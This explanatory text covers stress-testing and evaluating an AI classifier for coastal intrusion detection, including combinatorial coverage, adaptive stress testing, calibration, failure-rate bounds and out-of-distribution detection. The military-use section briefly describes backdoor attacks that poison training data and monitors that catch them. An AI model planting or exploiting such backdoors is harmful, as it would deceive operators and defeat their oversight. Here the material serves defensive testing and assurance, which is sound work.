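To find out how its own model would respond to an incursion during a storm, the coastal operator needs a stress test, which uses extreme or unusual cases to find failures. Real incursions during storms are too rare to supply those cases, so testers have to decide which conditions matter, choose combinations of them and produce the data.

### Listing the conditions

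Nobody can list every situation a system might meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point about driving, and asks instead that the tests cover every essential scenario in the original design. Testers usually describe the operating conditions as a set of factors, each with a few levels. For the coastal system, they might choose these ten:

| Factor | Levels |
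|---|---|
| Sea | Calm, moderate, rough, severe |
| Precipitation | None, light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Visibility | 10 km, 2 km, 550 m, 450 m |
| Light | Day, low sun, moonlit night, dark night |
| Coast | Open beach, cliffs, harbour, islands |
| Civil traffic | None, a few boats, normal, a fleet returning to harbour |
| Number of intruders | 0, 1, 4, 12 |
| Intruders' craft | Inflatable, fishing boat, jet ski, low-lying boat |
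| Arrival | Together, in a line, spread over an hour, from two directions |
| Sensor fault | None, wet camera lens, radar blind in one sector, thermal camera off |

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard methods for choosing the levels. Equivalence partitioning divides the inputs into classes that should all produce the same kind of behaviour, and tests one example from each. Boundary value analysis concentrates tests near the edges between classes. If the regulator approved the coastal system for visibility down to 500 m, tests at 550 m and 450 m will probably reveal more than tests at 5 km and 8 km.

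### Choosing combinations

Ten factors with four levels each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test. Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that, for every set of *t* factors, where *t* is small, each combination of their levels appears in at least one test. This is called *t*-way coverage. There are 45 ways to choose two factors out of ten, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so two-way coverage must include 720 pairs of levels. For three-way coverage, there are 120 ways to choose the factors and 64 combinations for each, or 7,680 triples.

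Each test case sets a level for all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. About 30 well-chosen cases can cover all 720 pairs, but they contain at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 triples, less than half of the total.

Testing a coordinated incursion in a storm requires a case that combines a severe sea, twelve intruders and a joint arrival. A two-way suite covers every pair of these conditions but may never include all three at once. Three-way coverage guarantees a case with all three, but not one in which the radar is also blind in one sector, since that takes four factors.

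Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that accidents often involve several conditions. In one of their examples, a camera failed to recognise a white truck because of the combination of its colour and what was behind it. They also explain that the usual tests of safety-critical software, which check that every condition and decision in the code has run, reveal little about how a neural network responds to a rare input.

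The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, shows this with altered pictures and questions. In the coastal system, suppose that testers merge precipitation and visibility into one weather factor with 16 levels. Two-way coverage must then pair every combination of precipitation and visibility with every level of each other factor, which takes at least 16 × 4 = 64 cases. With separate factors, about 30 cases are enough, but they cannot include all of these pairings. Both suites have "complete two-way coverage", so the phrase means little without the list of factors.

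Some combinations make no sense, since a single intruder cannot arrive in a line, and with no intruders there is no craft to choose. Removing these leaves 708 pairs and 606,208 full combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which deals with the European aviation regulator's requirements, recommends removing combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. It also suggests merging factors that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. However, if the rule is to cover every combination regardless of likelihood, rare ones must still be tested. An operator worried about incursions in storms should want that rule, because a test plan that drops unlikely combinations would drop this one early.

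### Comparing the training data with deployment

The same counting can show which combinations the training data lacks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) sets out the definition:

coverage difference = (*t*-way combinations in deployment but not in training) / (*t*-way combinations in deployment)

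A value of 0 means that the training data contains every combination found in deployment, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

Imagine a small training set with only four kinds of track:

- a harmless boat alone in moderate weather
- a harmless group in moderate weather
- a harmless boat alone in a storm
- an intruder alone in moderate weather

The deployment data consists of groups of intruders in a storm. "Intruder", "group" and "storm" each appear in training, so the one-way difference is 0. None of the three pairs (intruder with group, intruder with storm, and group with storm) appears in training, so the two-way difference is 1. A developer who only checked the training data for storms, groups and intruders separately would find nothing missing.

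Summarising the work on these measures, Kuhn explains that a large coverage difference can warn developers that a model may not transfer well to new conditions, and that it identifies which examples to collect for retraining. But the measure counts a combination as present after a single example. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of how often each combination appears. Uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always correct the effect. The coverage difference is therefore best used to find missing combinations, since it cannot predict accuracy on those that are present.

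*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a two-step check of the dataset for AI that prevents aircraft collisions. Developers first check whether the dataset reflects the range and density of the operating conditions, and add data where it does not. They then check that all the relevant combinations of conditions are present. This check comes second because the data added in the first step changes the combinations.

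All these measures need a record of the conditions behind each training example, and old recordings often lack one. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) plans new data collection for urban driving by comparing the intended conditions with the recorded ones, and it fills gaps in the record with data from a historical weather service. That service estimates past weather with a model, so its figures may differ from the conditions the vehicle met. A coastal operator would have the same problem with a ten-minute squall that passed between two weather stations.

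### Producing the cases

Once testers know which combinations they want, they have five main ways to produce them.

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | How real sensors, software and operators work together | Testers cannot order a storm, and a severe one endangers the crews |
| Artificial corruption | How one kind of damage changes the model's answer to the same scene | The damage may differ from real weather |
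| Withholding a condition from training | How a model handles real data of a kind it has never seen | Developers need recordings of the condition and must retrain the model |
| Simulation | How the model responds to thousands of combinations, including dangerous ones | The results depend on how accurate the simulator is |
| Generative world model | How the model responds to varied, realistic-looking scenes | The scenes may be physically wrong |

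With **artificial corruption**, testers add an effect such as fog to an existing picture, so they already know which boats the model should find. The fog must be physically realistic. Real fog hides distant boats far more than near ones, so software that fades the whole picture equally doesn't test how the model handles real fog. Corruption also doesn't change how people behave. A fishing fleet would have turned for harbour in a real storm, but a picture altered to look stormy still shows it at sea.

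**Withholding a condition** from training, as in the cyclone experiment, leaves no doubt that the test data is realistic. Strictly speaking, it tests the training method rather than the model in service, because the operator will want to use a model trained on all the data. It also cannot test a storm worse than any on record.

**Simulation** can go beyond recorded data. Testers can also combine the two by adding simulated radar echoes from boats to a recording of a real storm, which keeps the clutter real. The software still has to calculate when waves would have hidden each boat, or the boats will be too easy to detect.

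**A generative world model** is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes develop, then generates new scenes in response to actions. It saves testers from building each scene by hand, but it may be least reliable in the rare conditions they most need to test. The weather models trained without strong cyclones predicted that strong cyclones would weaken, and a world model trained without severe storms might likewise generate storms that are too mild. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging driving tests generated by world models, therefore records whether each outcome is valid enough to count as evidence. It also measures how well the tests cover pairs of factors, such as type of interaction and level of risk, because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour.

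### Searching for failures

A coverage plan spreads tests evenly, so most of them may cover cases the system handles easily. Adaptive stress testing uses the result of each test to look for harder cases. It needs a simulator and a list of disturbances, such as a burst of rain or a change in a boat's course, with an estimate of how likely each one is. It can test a system without access to its internals.

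1. The simulator sets up a scene.
2. A learning program, called the agent, chooses the next disturbance.
3. The simulator works out the consequences and passes the new sensor data to the system, which responds.
4. The agent receives a reward, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system fails or the scene ends.
5. Over many scenes, the agent learns to choose disturbances that earn higher total rewards.

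The standard reward has three parts. If the scene ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or more. If it ends without a failure, the agent loses points in proportion to the "miss distance", a measure of how far the system was from failing. At every other step, the agent receives ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the disturbance it chose. This value is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.

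The last part steers the search towards plausible failures. A sequence that leads to a failure through three disturbances, each with a probability of 20%, scores 3 × ln(0.2) = −4.8. Another, with two disturbances at 90% each and one at 0.1%, scores −7.1. The agent prefers the first, which is about ten times as likely to occur (0.8% against 0.08%).

For the coastal system, a failure could be defined as the model assigning a real intruder's track to a harmless class with at least 90% confidence. If that confidence peaked at 70%, the miss distance would be 20 percentage points. The agent could use this distance to learn from scenes that fell short of a failure.

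*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated ship with collision-avoidance software. The agent controlled two other ships and tried to cause a collision. It could give each of them up to five new waypoints, and only when that ship came within 300 m of its current waypoint. It could turn a ship's route by no more than 30 degrees at a time. These limits were meant to stop the two ships from chasing their target in ways no real crew would.

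After training on 100 traffic situations, the agent caused a collision in 68 of them. Over five separate training runs, the collision rate averaged 66.8% and ranged from 64% to 69%. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores. Two other learning algorithms averaged 65.2% and 51.8%. An earlier version with one hostile ship had found only near-collisions. This suggests that ships attacking together are harder to avoid, but the researchers also changed the reward and the algorithm, so the second ship may not explain the difference.

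The agent was steering ships at the target on purpose, so the 68% is not the chance of a collision at sea. The figure also comes from the same 100 situations the agent had trained on. The researchers compared the algorithms with each other but not with ships steered at random, so it is unclear how much of the result came from learning.

In one of the 100 situations, the agent with the best average found no collision, but the one with the worst average did, by sending a slow ship on a wide intercepting course. A search that finds no failure therefore does not prove there is none. The researchers also replaced the software with a version that turned to port instead of starboard. The trained agent's success rate fell from 68% to 19%, but after more training against both versions, it succeeded in 55% of cases against either one. The initial drop did not show that the new version was much safer.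 An operator who updates its model and repeats an old set of hard cases could likewise mistake a drop in failures for an improvement in safety.

The ln(*p*) reward works well for weather, because testers can estimate probabilities from weather records. It works less well for an opponent, since intruders may choose an approach because nobody has tried it before. Sitorus and colleagues had no statistics on hostile ships, so they penalised sharp changes of course instead. Testers of the coastal system could similarly score the weather by its probability and limit the boats only by what they can physically do.

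Simulators can be slow, which limits how many cases a search can try. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict which cases will fail, then checks the most promising ones in the full simulator, up to a fixed limit. It also counts how many distinct kinds of failure the search has found, because near-copies of the same failure add little.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not measure how common they are. Rare failures would hardly ever appear if testers simulated scenes at their natural frequencies, so testers can use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give those results less weight. Each result counts *p*/*q* times, where *p* is the condition's probability in reality and *q* is its probability in the test. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance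 Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) explains that a well-chosen *q* can make the estimate much less noisy for the same number of runs.

In an invented example, testers simulate 1,000 incursions and set half of them in storms, although storms occur only 2% of the time. To correct for this, they weight each storm run by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each run in moderate weather by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The system misses the intruders in 150 of the 500 storm runs and in none of the others, so the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.6%. With storms at their natural frequency, the testers would expect only about six failures in 1,000 runs and would need about 29,000 runs for an equally precise estimate.

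The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. A single failure in the moderate-weather runs would have raised it from 0.6% to 0.8%. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a common method for choosing *q* becomes less stable when failures occur in several separate regions, such as thick fog and heavy clutter. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but that it is hard to tell how far to trust a particular estimate based on few simulations.

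A more basic difficulty is that the calculation needs the true probability *p*, which an opponent can change by choosing when to act. If the intruders come only in storms, *p* for a storm is 100% and each storm run has a weight of 2, so the same 150 failures give a failure rate of 30% instead of 0.6%. For a deliberate incursion, reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of weather is safer than combining them into one figure.

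### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A failure in a simulator may be caused by the simulator itself. If the simulated waves differ from real ones in ways that affect the model, the model could fail on them and still handle real waves well. If the simulated clutter is too weak, the system will pass tests that it would fail at sea, which is the more dangerous error.

Testers should check the simulator's extreme values as well as its averages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but inaccurate for extreme values, and gives an example with seven real and seven simulated network delays. The simulated delays average 16.6 and the real ones 20.3, so the simulated average is 18% lower. At the 95th percentile, the simulated delay is 28.4 and the real one 42.5, which is a 33% gap. For the coastal system, testers should compare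 the strongest simulated wave echoes with the strongest real ones, because the strongest echoes are the most likely to hide a boat.

Testers can also repeat some simulated cases at sea. If they re-create 20 simulated failures in conditions that are safe for the crews and the system fails in 12, the simulator is a useful but imperfect guide. They also need to repeat some simulated passes, or they will miss failures that the simulator does not produce. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) builds this kind of comparison into the search for test cases. It defines the gap between prediction and reality as the real chance of failure minus the predicted chance, and uses each new test result to reduce it.

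This check is limited in severe storms because it is too dangerous to send twelve small boats into one. Agreement between the simulator and real trials in moderate seas makes the simulator more credible, but cannot confirm its results for severe storms. A simulated failure is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but if the system passes a simulated severe storm, that is only weak evidence that it is safe.

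### Testing for military use

The National Academies warned the US Air Force in 2023 that AI models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar data. They define AI corruption to include heavy rain or fog that distorts sensor data, as well as deliberate attacks. They expect performance tests in operational conditions to reveal such effects, and say the results may lead developers to retrain the model.

In a backdoor attack, an opponent tampers with the training data so that the model fails only when its input contains a particular signal. Testing every possible signal is impossible, so the National Academies recommend a monitor that tracks the model's performance in use. Testers then simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. The coastal operator could test its monitor the same way, using storm data on which the model is known to fail, without needing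 a list of every dangerous storm.

The National Academies also describe slower changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, and note that even updating a sensor's software can alter the data. A stress test can therefore go out of date without any change to the model.

Richard and colleagues argue that military command and control is harder to test than driving because an opponent tries to create situations that nobody specified. Developers of self-driving cars can state many of the operating conditions in advance, such as weather, road types and speeds. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that existing methods cannot support broad claims about AI agents that choose their own tools and sources of information. They think narrower claims are possible, such as that a system can be trusted in one stated role under stated conditions.

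In one of their scenarios, which resembles the coastal adviser, an agent tracks activity at sea and decides for itself which sensors and vessels to get information from. If testers change the weather, the agent may also consult different sources, so the testers can't tell which change affected its advice.

Their argument excludes conventional machine learning, so it applies more to the language model that advises the duty officer than to the classifier. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred it largely from how these agents work, not from experiments. Part of the difficulty remains for the classifier. Testers can specify the sea, the light and the sensor faults about as well as a car developer can, but any list of arrival patterns covers only the tactics they have thought of. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Software-Defined Defence* that testing methods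 from civilian industry still need validation against real opposition. Their institute, fortiss, offers to take part in that work.

### A test matrix for the coastal system

The cases below focus on the combination that matters most to the operator. They would supplement a three-way suite built from the ten factors.

| Weather | Craft | Source of the data | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
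| Moderate | One intruder | Field trial, repeated with a simulated boat in a real recording | Ordinary performance |
| Moderate | Twelve intruders arriving together | Field trial, repeated with simulated boats in a real recording | Coordination alone |
| Severe storm | No intruders | Real recordings | False alarms caused by weather |
| Severe storm | One intruder | Simulated boat in a real recording | The storm alone |
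| Severe storm | Twelve intruders arriving together | Simulated boats in the same recording | Storm and coordination combined |
| Severe storm | Twelve intruders spread over an hour | Simulated boats in the same recording | A change of tactics |
| Severe storm | Twelve fishing boats heading for harbour | Real recordings if available, otherwise simulation | False alarms caused by innocent groups |
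| Severe storm, radar blind in one sector | Twelve intruders arriving together | Simulation | A sensor fault during the incursion |
| Chosen by the search | Up to twelve intruders | Adaptive stress testing | Failures that nobody thought to list |

The matrix varies the storm and the coordination separately and then together, so that testers can see whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the model gives a confident all-clear to 2% of single intruders in moderate weather, 5% of intruders in a group in moderate weather and 15% of single intruders in a storm. Coordination adds 3 percentage points and the storm adds 13. If these were the only effects, the rate for a group in a storm would be 2 + 3 + 13 = 18%. A measured rate of 40% would mean the combination adds another 22 points.

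This comparison is fair only if the boats come from the same source in all four cases. If testers used real boats in moderate weather and simulated boats in the storm, the 13 points could come from the simulation, so the matrix repeats both field trials with simulated boats. The repeats also check the simulator, because the model should make mistakes about equally often on simulated and real boats in similar seas. Developers must keep all these recordings out of the training data, or the storm will no longer be unfamiliar to the model.

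## How is dangerous over-confidence measured, and what does a passed test prove?

The test matrix gives the coastal operator a long list of answers, each with a confidence figure and a note of whether the answer was right. The usual summary is accuracy, which ignores the confidence figures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system is capable of rather than how dependably it works under stated conditions.

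### Two models in the same storm

Suppose testers run two models on the same 200 storm cases. The system acts without a human check at 90% confidence or above.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 140 | 130 |
| Wrong, below 90% confidence | 15 | 65 |
| Wrong, at 90% or above | 45 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Confident-error rate | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The confident-error rate is the share of all test cases in which the model is wrong but confident enough for the system to act. An operator who chose model A for its accuracy would get ten more right answers than with model B, but also 40 more mistakes that nobody checks. With 200 independent cases, the 95% confidence intervals for this rate are about 17–29% for A and 1–6% for B, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

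The confident-error rate can also be misleading. A model that never reaches 90% confidence has a rate of zero, but it sends every track to the operator.

### Risk and coverage

Testers therefore also need the coverage, the share of cases that the system handles without a person. Suppose model A gives 120 right answers at 90% confidence or above, and model B gives 80. Including wrong answers at that confidence, A covers 165 of 200 cases (82.5%) and B covers 85 (42.5%). Among the cases the system handles itself, A is wrong in 27% (45/165) and B in 6% (5/85).

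Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call these last two figures the selective risk. Their "generalized risk" divides by all cases instead, so it equals the confident-error rate when answers are scored as right or wrong. The selective risk helps an officer judge how far to trust an answer the system has already acted on, while the confident-error rate helps the operator estimate how many unchecked mistakes to expect overall.

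A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, and it also lowers the risk if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The curve shows whether a stricter threshold would remove model A's 45 confident errors. A threshold of 95% would remove most of them if the model made them with 91% confidence, but almost none if it made them with 99.9% confidence.

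Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which can favour the worse method. Suppose ten answers are sorted by confidence and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the selective risk is 1 when the system accepts one answer, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on down to 1/10, for an average of 0.29. Swapping the wrong answer with the one in second place lowers the average by about a third, to 0.19. With generalized risk, the same swap lowers the average only from 0.10 to 0.09.

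Traub and colleagues found this problem on CIFAR-10 photographs. A method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors got a better result on the usual area score, because the other method had very high confidence in a few of its 446 errors. Those few photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When the researchers switched to generalized risk, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets.

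For a particular application, it makes more sense to measure the risk at the operator's chosen threshold, which is 90% for the coastal system, than to use an area score. Any area score averages over thresholds that the operator will never use, even if it emphasises the confident errors that the operator fears.

A curve measured in good weather may not hold in bad weather. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15% while coverage stayed close to 100%. Setting aside low-confidence answers gave almost no protection because there were so few.

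### Calibration error in bad weather

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can reveal this failure if testers compute it separately for each kind of weather. Lehmann and colleagues gave every encoder the same ordinary colour images on two of the datasets they used. On those datasets, the calibration error for clean images was about 2 percentage points, both for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and for general-purpose ones. At the third grade of cloud severity, it was 44 points for the satellite and aerial encoders and 25 for the general-purpose ones. Across the study, the encoders' ranking on clean images did little to predict their ranking at that severity. The researchers also checked 152 papers that present satellite-image models, and none reported calibration.

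The clouds were simulated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings from artificially damaged images may not hold for real changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as images from a different hospital scanner. Improving calibration on the shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so testers need to report calibration on both.

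Calibration error also depends on how testers sort the predictions into bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right. With one bin from 90% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the error is zero. The under-confidence at 91% cancels out the over-confidence at 99%. With a separate bin for each group, both bins show a gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues add that small test sets make the measure less reliable. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of methods for correcting confidence, notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate calibration.

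A useless model can also get a perfect calibration score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are intruders. The earlier model, which gave every track a 1% chance of being an intruder, has zero calibration error on its intruder probability. A better model that gives the ten intruders 80% and every other track 1% has an error of 1.2 percentage points.

The Brier score ranks the two models correctly. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an intruder, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The useless model scores 0.0099 and the better one 0.0005. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the Brier score as a main measure and calibration error only as a secondary one, partly to stop uninformative models from looking good. But the Brier score doesn't depend on the 90% threshold, so it cannot replace the confident-error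 rate.

### Weighting errors by harm

None of these scores distinguishes a dismissed intruder from a bird labelled as clutter. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the US military's definition of risk, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Testers can do the same by weighting each kind of error by its severity and adding up the weighted errors.

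Suppose model A's 45 confident errors are 43 false alarms and two dismissed intruders, while all five of model B's are dismissed intruders. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a dismissed intruder as *w* units, the total is 43 + 2*w* for A and 5*w* for B. When *w* is 10, B is better because its total is 50 and A's is 63. When *w* is 20, A is better because its total is 83 and B's is 100. A becomes the better model once *w* exceeds about 14, and testing cannot determine whether the true value is above or below that.

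Checking tracks by hand also takes effort, which can be counted as a penalty of half a unit per referral. Model A refers 35 cases to the operator and model B refers 115. With a *w* of 10, the totals become 80.5 for A and 107.5 for B, so A is now better. Whoever sets the penalties can therefore decide which model ranks first. Testers should fix the penalties before they see the results, and publish the number of errors of each kind so that others can apply different penalties.

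### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every test. If its chance of failing is *p* in each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

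After 200 clean tests, meaning tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If the model fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tests in total. If the developers retrain the model to correct that failure, strictly the count restarts from zero because the retrained model is a new model.

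The bound assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers produce 30,000 cases by adding 300 simulated approaches to each of 100 storm recordings. If the result depends entirely on the recording, they effectively have 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.01%. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between results from the same recording makes a large difference. A standard rough correction then divides the number of tests by 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, which leaves about 970 tests and a bound of 0.3%. If the system passes every test, the results cannot show which correction is right, because correlation cannot be estimated from results that are all the same.

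The tests must also be a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Hand-picked scenarios can make the result too pessimistic if they include many hard cases, or too optimistic if they leave out cases the testers did not think of. Combinatorial suites and adaptive searches are not random samples either, so passing one does not give a failure rate for normal use.

Random sampling produces few tests of rare situations. If 2% of 30,000 random tests are in storms and 0.5% of those involve a coordinated group, the testers have 600 storm tests and only three with both conditions. If the model passes all three, the testers can rule out only failure rates above 63%. An opponent can wait for a storm, so the operator needs a separate random sample of tests with both conditions.

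### Why testing alone is not enough

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* hours without one. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of *m* more failure-free hours after the first *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is close to one half when *m* equals *n*. A single system would need about 115,000 years to complete a billion failure-free hours.

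Engineers can test a system less if they have other reasons to trust it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already highly confident in the design, *n* hours without failure can support a claim about roughly 10*n* more hours. Operators can then build confidence in stages, as each period without failure supports a claim about a longer one. The initial confidence normally comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider feasible for machine learning.

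They therefore recommend relying less on the trained model. A guard is a simpler component that can overrule it. In the coastal system, a guard could keep any track within 2 km of the shore on the display, whatever the model's confidence. Defence in depth adds several such layers. The researchers also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small, tightly specified parts, called "micro-ODDs", because it is easier to justify confidence in a model for each part than for everything at once.

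Using two layers of detection can make a demanding target easier to test. If the model and the guard each miss 1 intruder in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same intruder about 1 time in 10,000. About 300 tests of each component without a miss would roughly support this figure, instead of 30,000 tests of the whole system. But the guard works only if the radar has detected the boat. A storm that hides the boat from the radar makes both layers fail, so testers also need evidence that the misses are independent.

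Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has shifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" and should shift back. Their argument fits the coastal case, because changing what happens to a track after the classifier dismisses it may be more practical than proving that the classifier almost never makes a confident mistake.

### Deciding whether a system is ready

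The US military rates new technology on a nine-point scale of Technology Readiness Levels. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale is inadequate for AI. A model could reach level 7, which requires a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. The paper proposes five additional criteria.

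| Criterion | What assessors would check | What has no set value |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system's behaviour stays within commanders' aims, the law and the rules of engagement | How much alignment is enough |
| Justified confidence | Test evidence of reliable performance, including under stress | The acceptable error rate and the number of tests |
| Governance | Oversight, monitoring, control of model versions and a way to stop the system | How to tell working procedures from paperwork |
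| Data readiness | Whether training and test data cover the expected conditions | How much data, and how varied |
| Human readiness | Whether operators have the training to use the system and know its limits | How much understanding and trust is appropriate |

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on all five, although commanders could deploy it with a known shortfall in an urgent case. The coastal system would probably do badly on data readiness because its training data includes no coordinated incursion during a storm. Assessors could then require more data or forbid automatic all-clears in storms.

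Browne and Bailey acknowledge that alignment, governance and human readiness are hard to quantify. They say an AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases, but they don't connect the number of tests to a failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. They also suggest that mathematical verification could prove that a system follows a rule such as never firing unless the model classifies the target as hostile with over 99% confidence. But an over-confident model could satisfy this rule and still fire at the wrong target.

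The framework from Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, is instead organised around explicit written claims about the system, with evidence collected for each one. Developers prepare the claims, establish them through repeated assessment and improvement, then maintain them by monitoring the system in use. The framework addresses many of the same issues as the five criteria, but gives more detail on the order of the work and on reassessing the system after changes or incidents. Browne and Bailey give more detail on what can go wrong with data and operators.

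The main claim in the Kapusta framework applies to the system only "while operating within its defined scope". If the developers leave severe storms out of the scope, the claim can be true even if the system fails in every severe storm. Monitoring should detect that the system has left its scope, but the operator still has to watch the coast. The researchers recognise that some rare events matter anyway. In their example, a passenger jet lands on a highway, and people would still expect a self-driving car to avoid a collision.

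### Pass criteria

The US Federal Aviation Administration expects catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this as less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby use this standard to show how far testing falls short. The standard limits how often a catastrophe may happen, but does not specify how a trained model should behave on an unfamiliar input. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a system may have to disengage when it leaves its operating conditions.

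Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk for defence, and leave developers to establish the criteria for each system. Browne and Bailey set no numerical threshold either, so an operator that follows either framework must choose its own threshold.

For the coastal system, a failure could be any test in which the system dismisses at least one of twelve intruders with 90% confidence or more during a severe storm. The operator might require a failure rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence. It might also require a minimum coverage, so that the model cannot pass by referring every track. Showing the required failure rate would take 299 tests without a failure, or 473 tests with one failure. If each test needs a different storm and the coast has ten severe storms a year, recording 299 storms would take about 30 years, so the operator would have to rely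 largely on simulated storms.

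## How can a trained model be made to flag unfamiliar inputs?

Tests can't cover every storm or tactic, so the coastal operator also needs a warning while the system is running. The 90% threshold already sends doubtful tracks to a person, but confident mistakes get past it. An OOD detector adds a separate score for how unfamiliar each track is. Many detectors work with a model that developers have already trained, and they leave its answers unchanged. They follow a common pattern:

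1. The detector computes a score for each input from the model's outputs or its internal signals.
2. Developers compute the same score for familiar inputs that they kept out of training. They set a threshold that accepts a chosen share of these inputs, usually 95%.
3. In use, the detector flags any input whose score falls on the unfamiliar side of the threshold.

Setting the threshold this way requires no unfamiliar examples, so it suits an operator who has no recordings of incursions in storms. It also fixes the false alarm rate in advance at one in 20 ordinary tracks, but only for tracks like those used to set the threshold. The scores below rate one input at a time, so detecting a group of boats that each look ordinary still requires the methods for collective anomalies.

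### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar tracks score 1, 2, 3 and 6 for strangeness, and three unfamiliar tracks score 4, 5 and 7. The unfamiliar track has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

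FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With its threshold raised to accept 95% of ordinary tracks, the detector in the earlier storm example caught 44% of novel ones, so its FPR95 is 56%. Yet its AUROC is about 86%, within the 80–90% range that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) loosely describe as "good" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, though they admit that the label is debatable.

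Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. The same example had 11 correct flags and 50 false ones in moderate weather, so only 18% of the flags were correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common each kind of input is.

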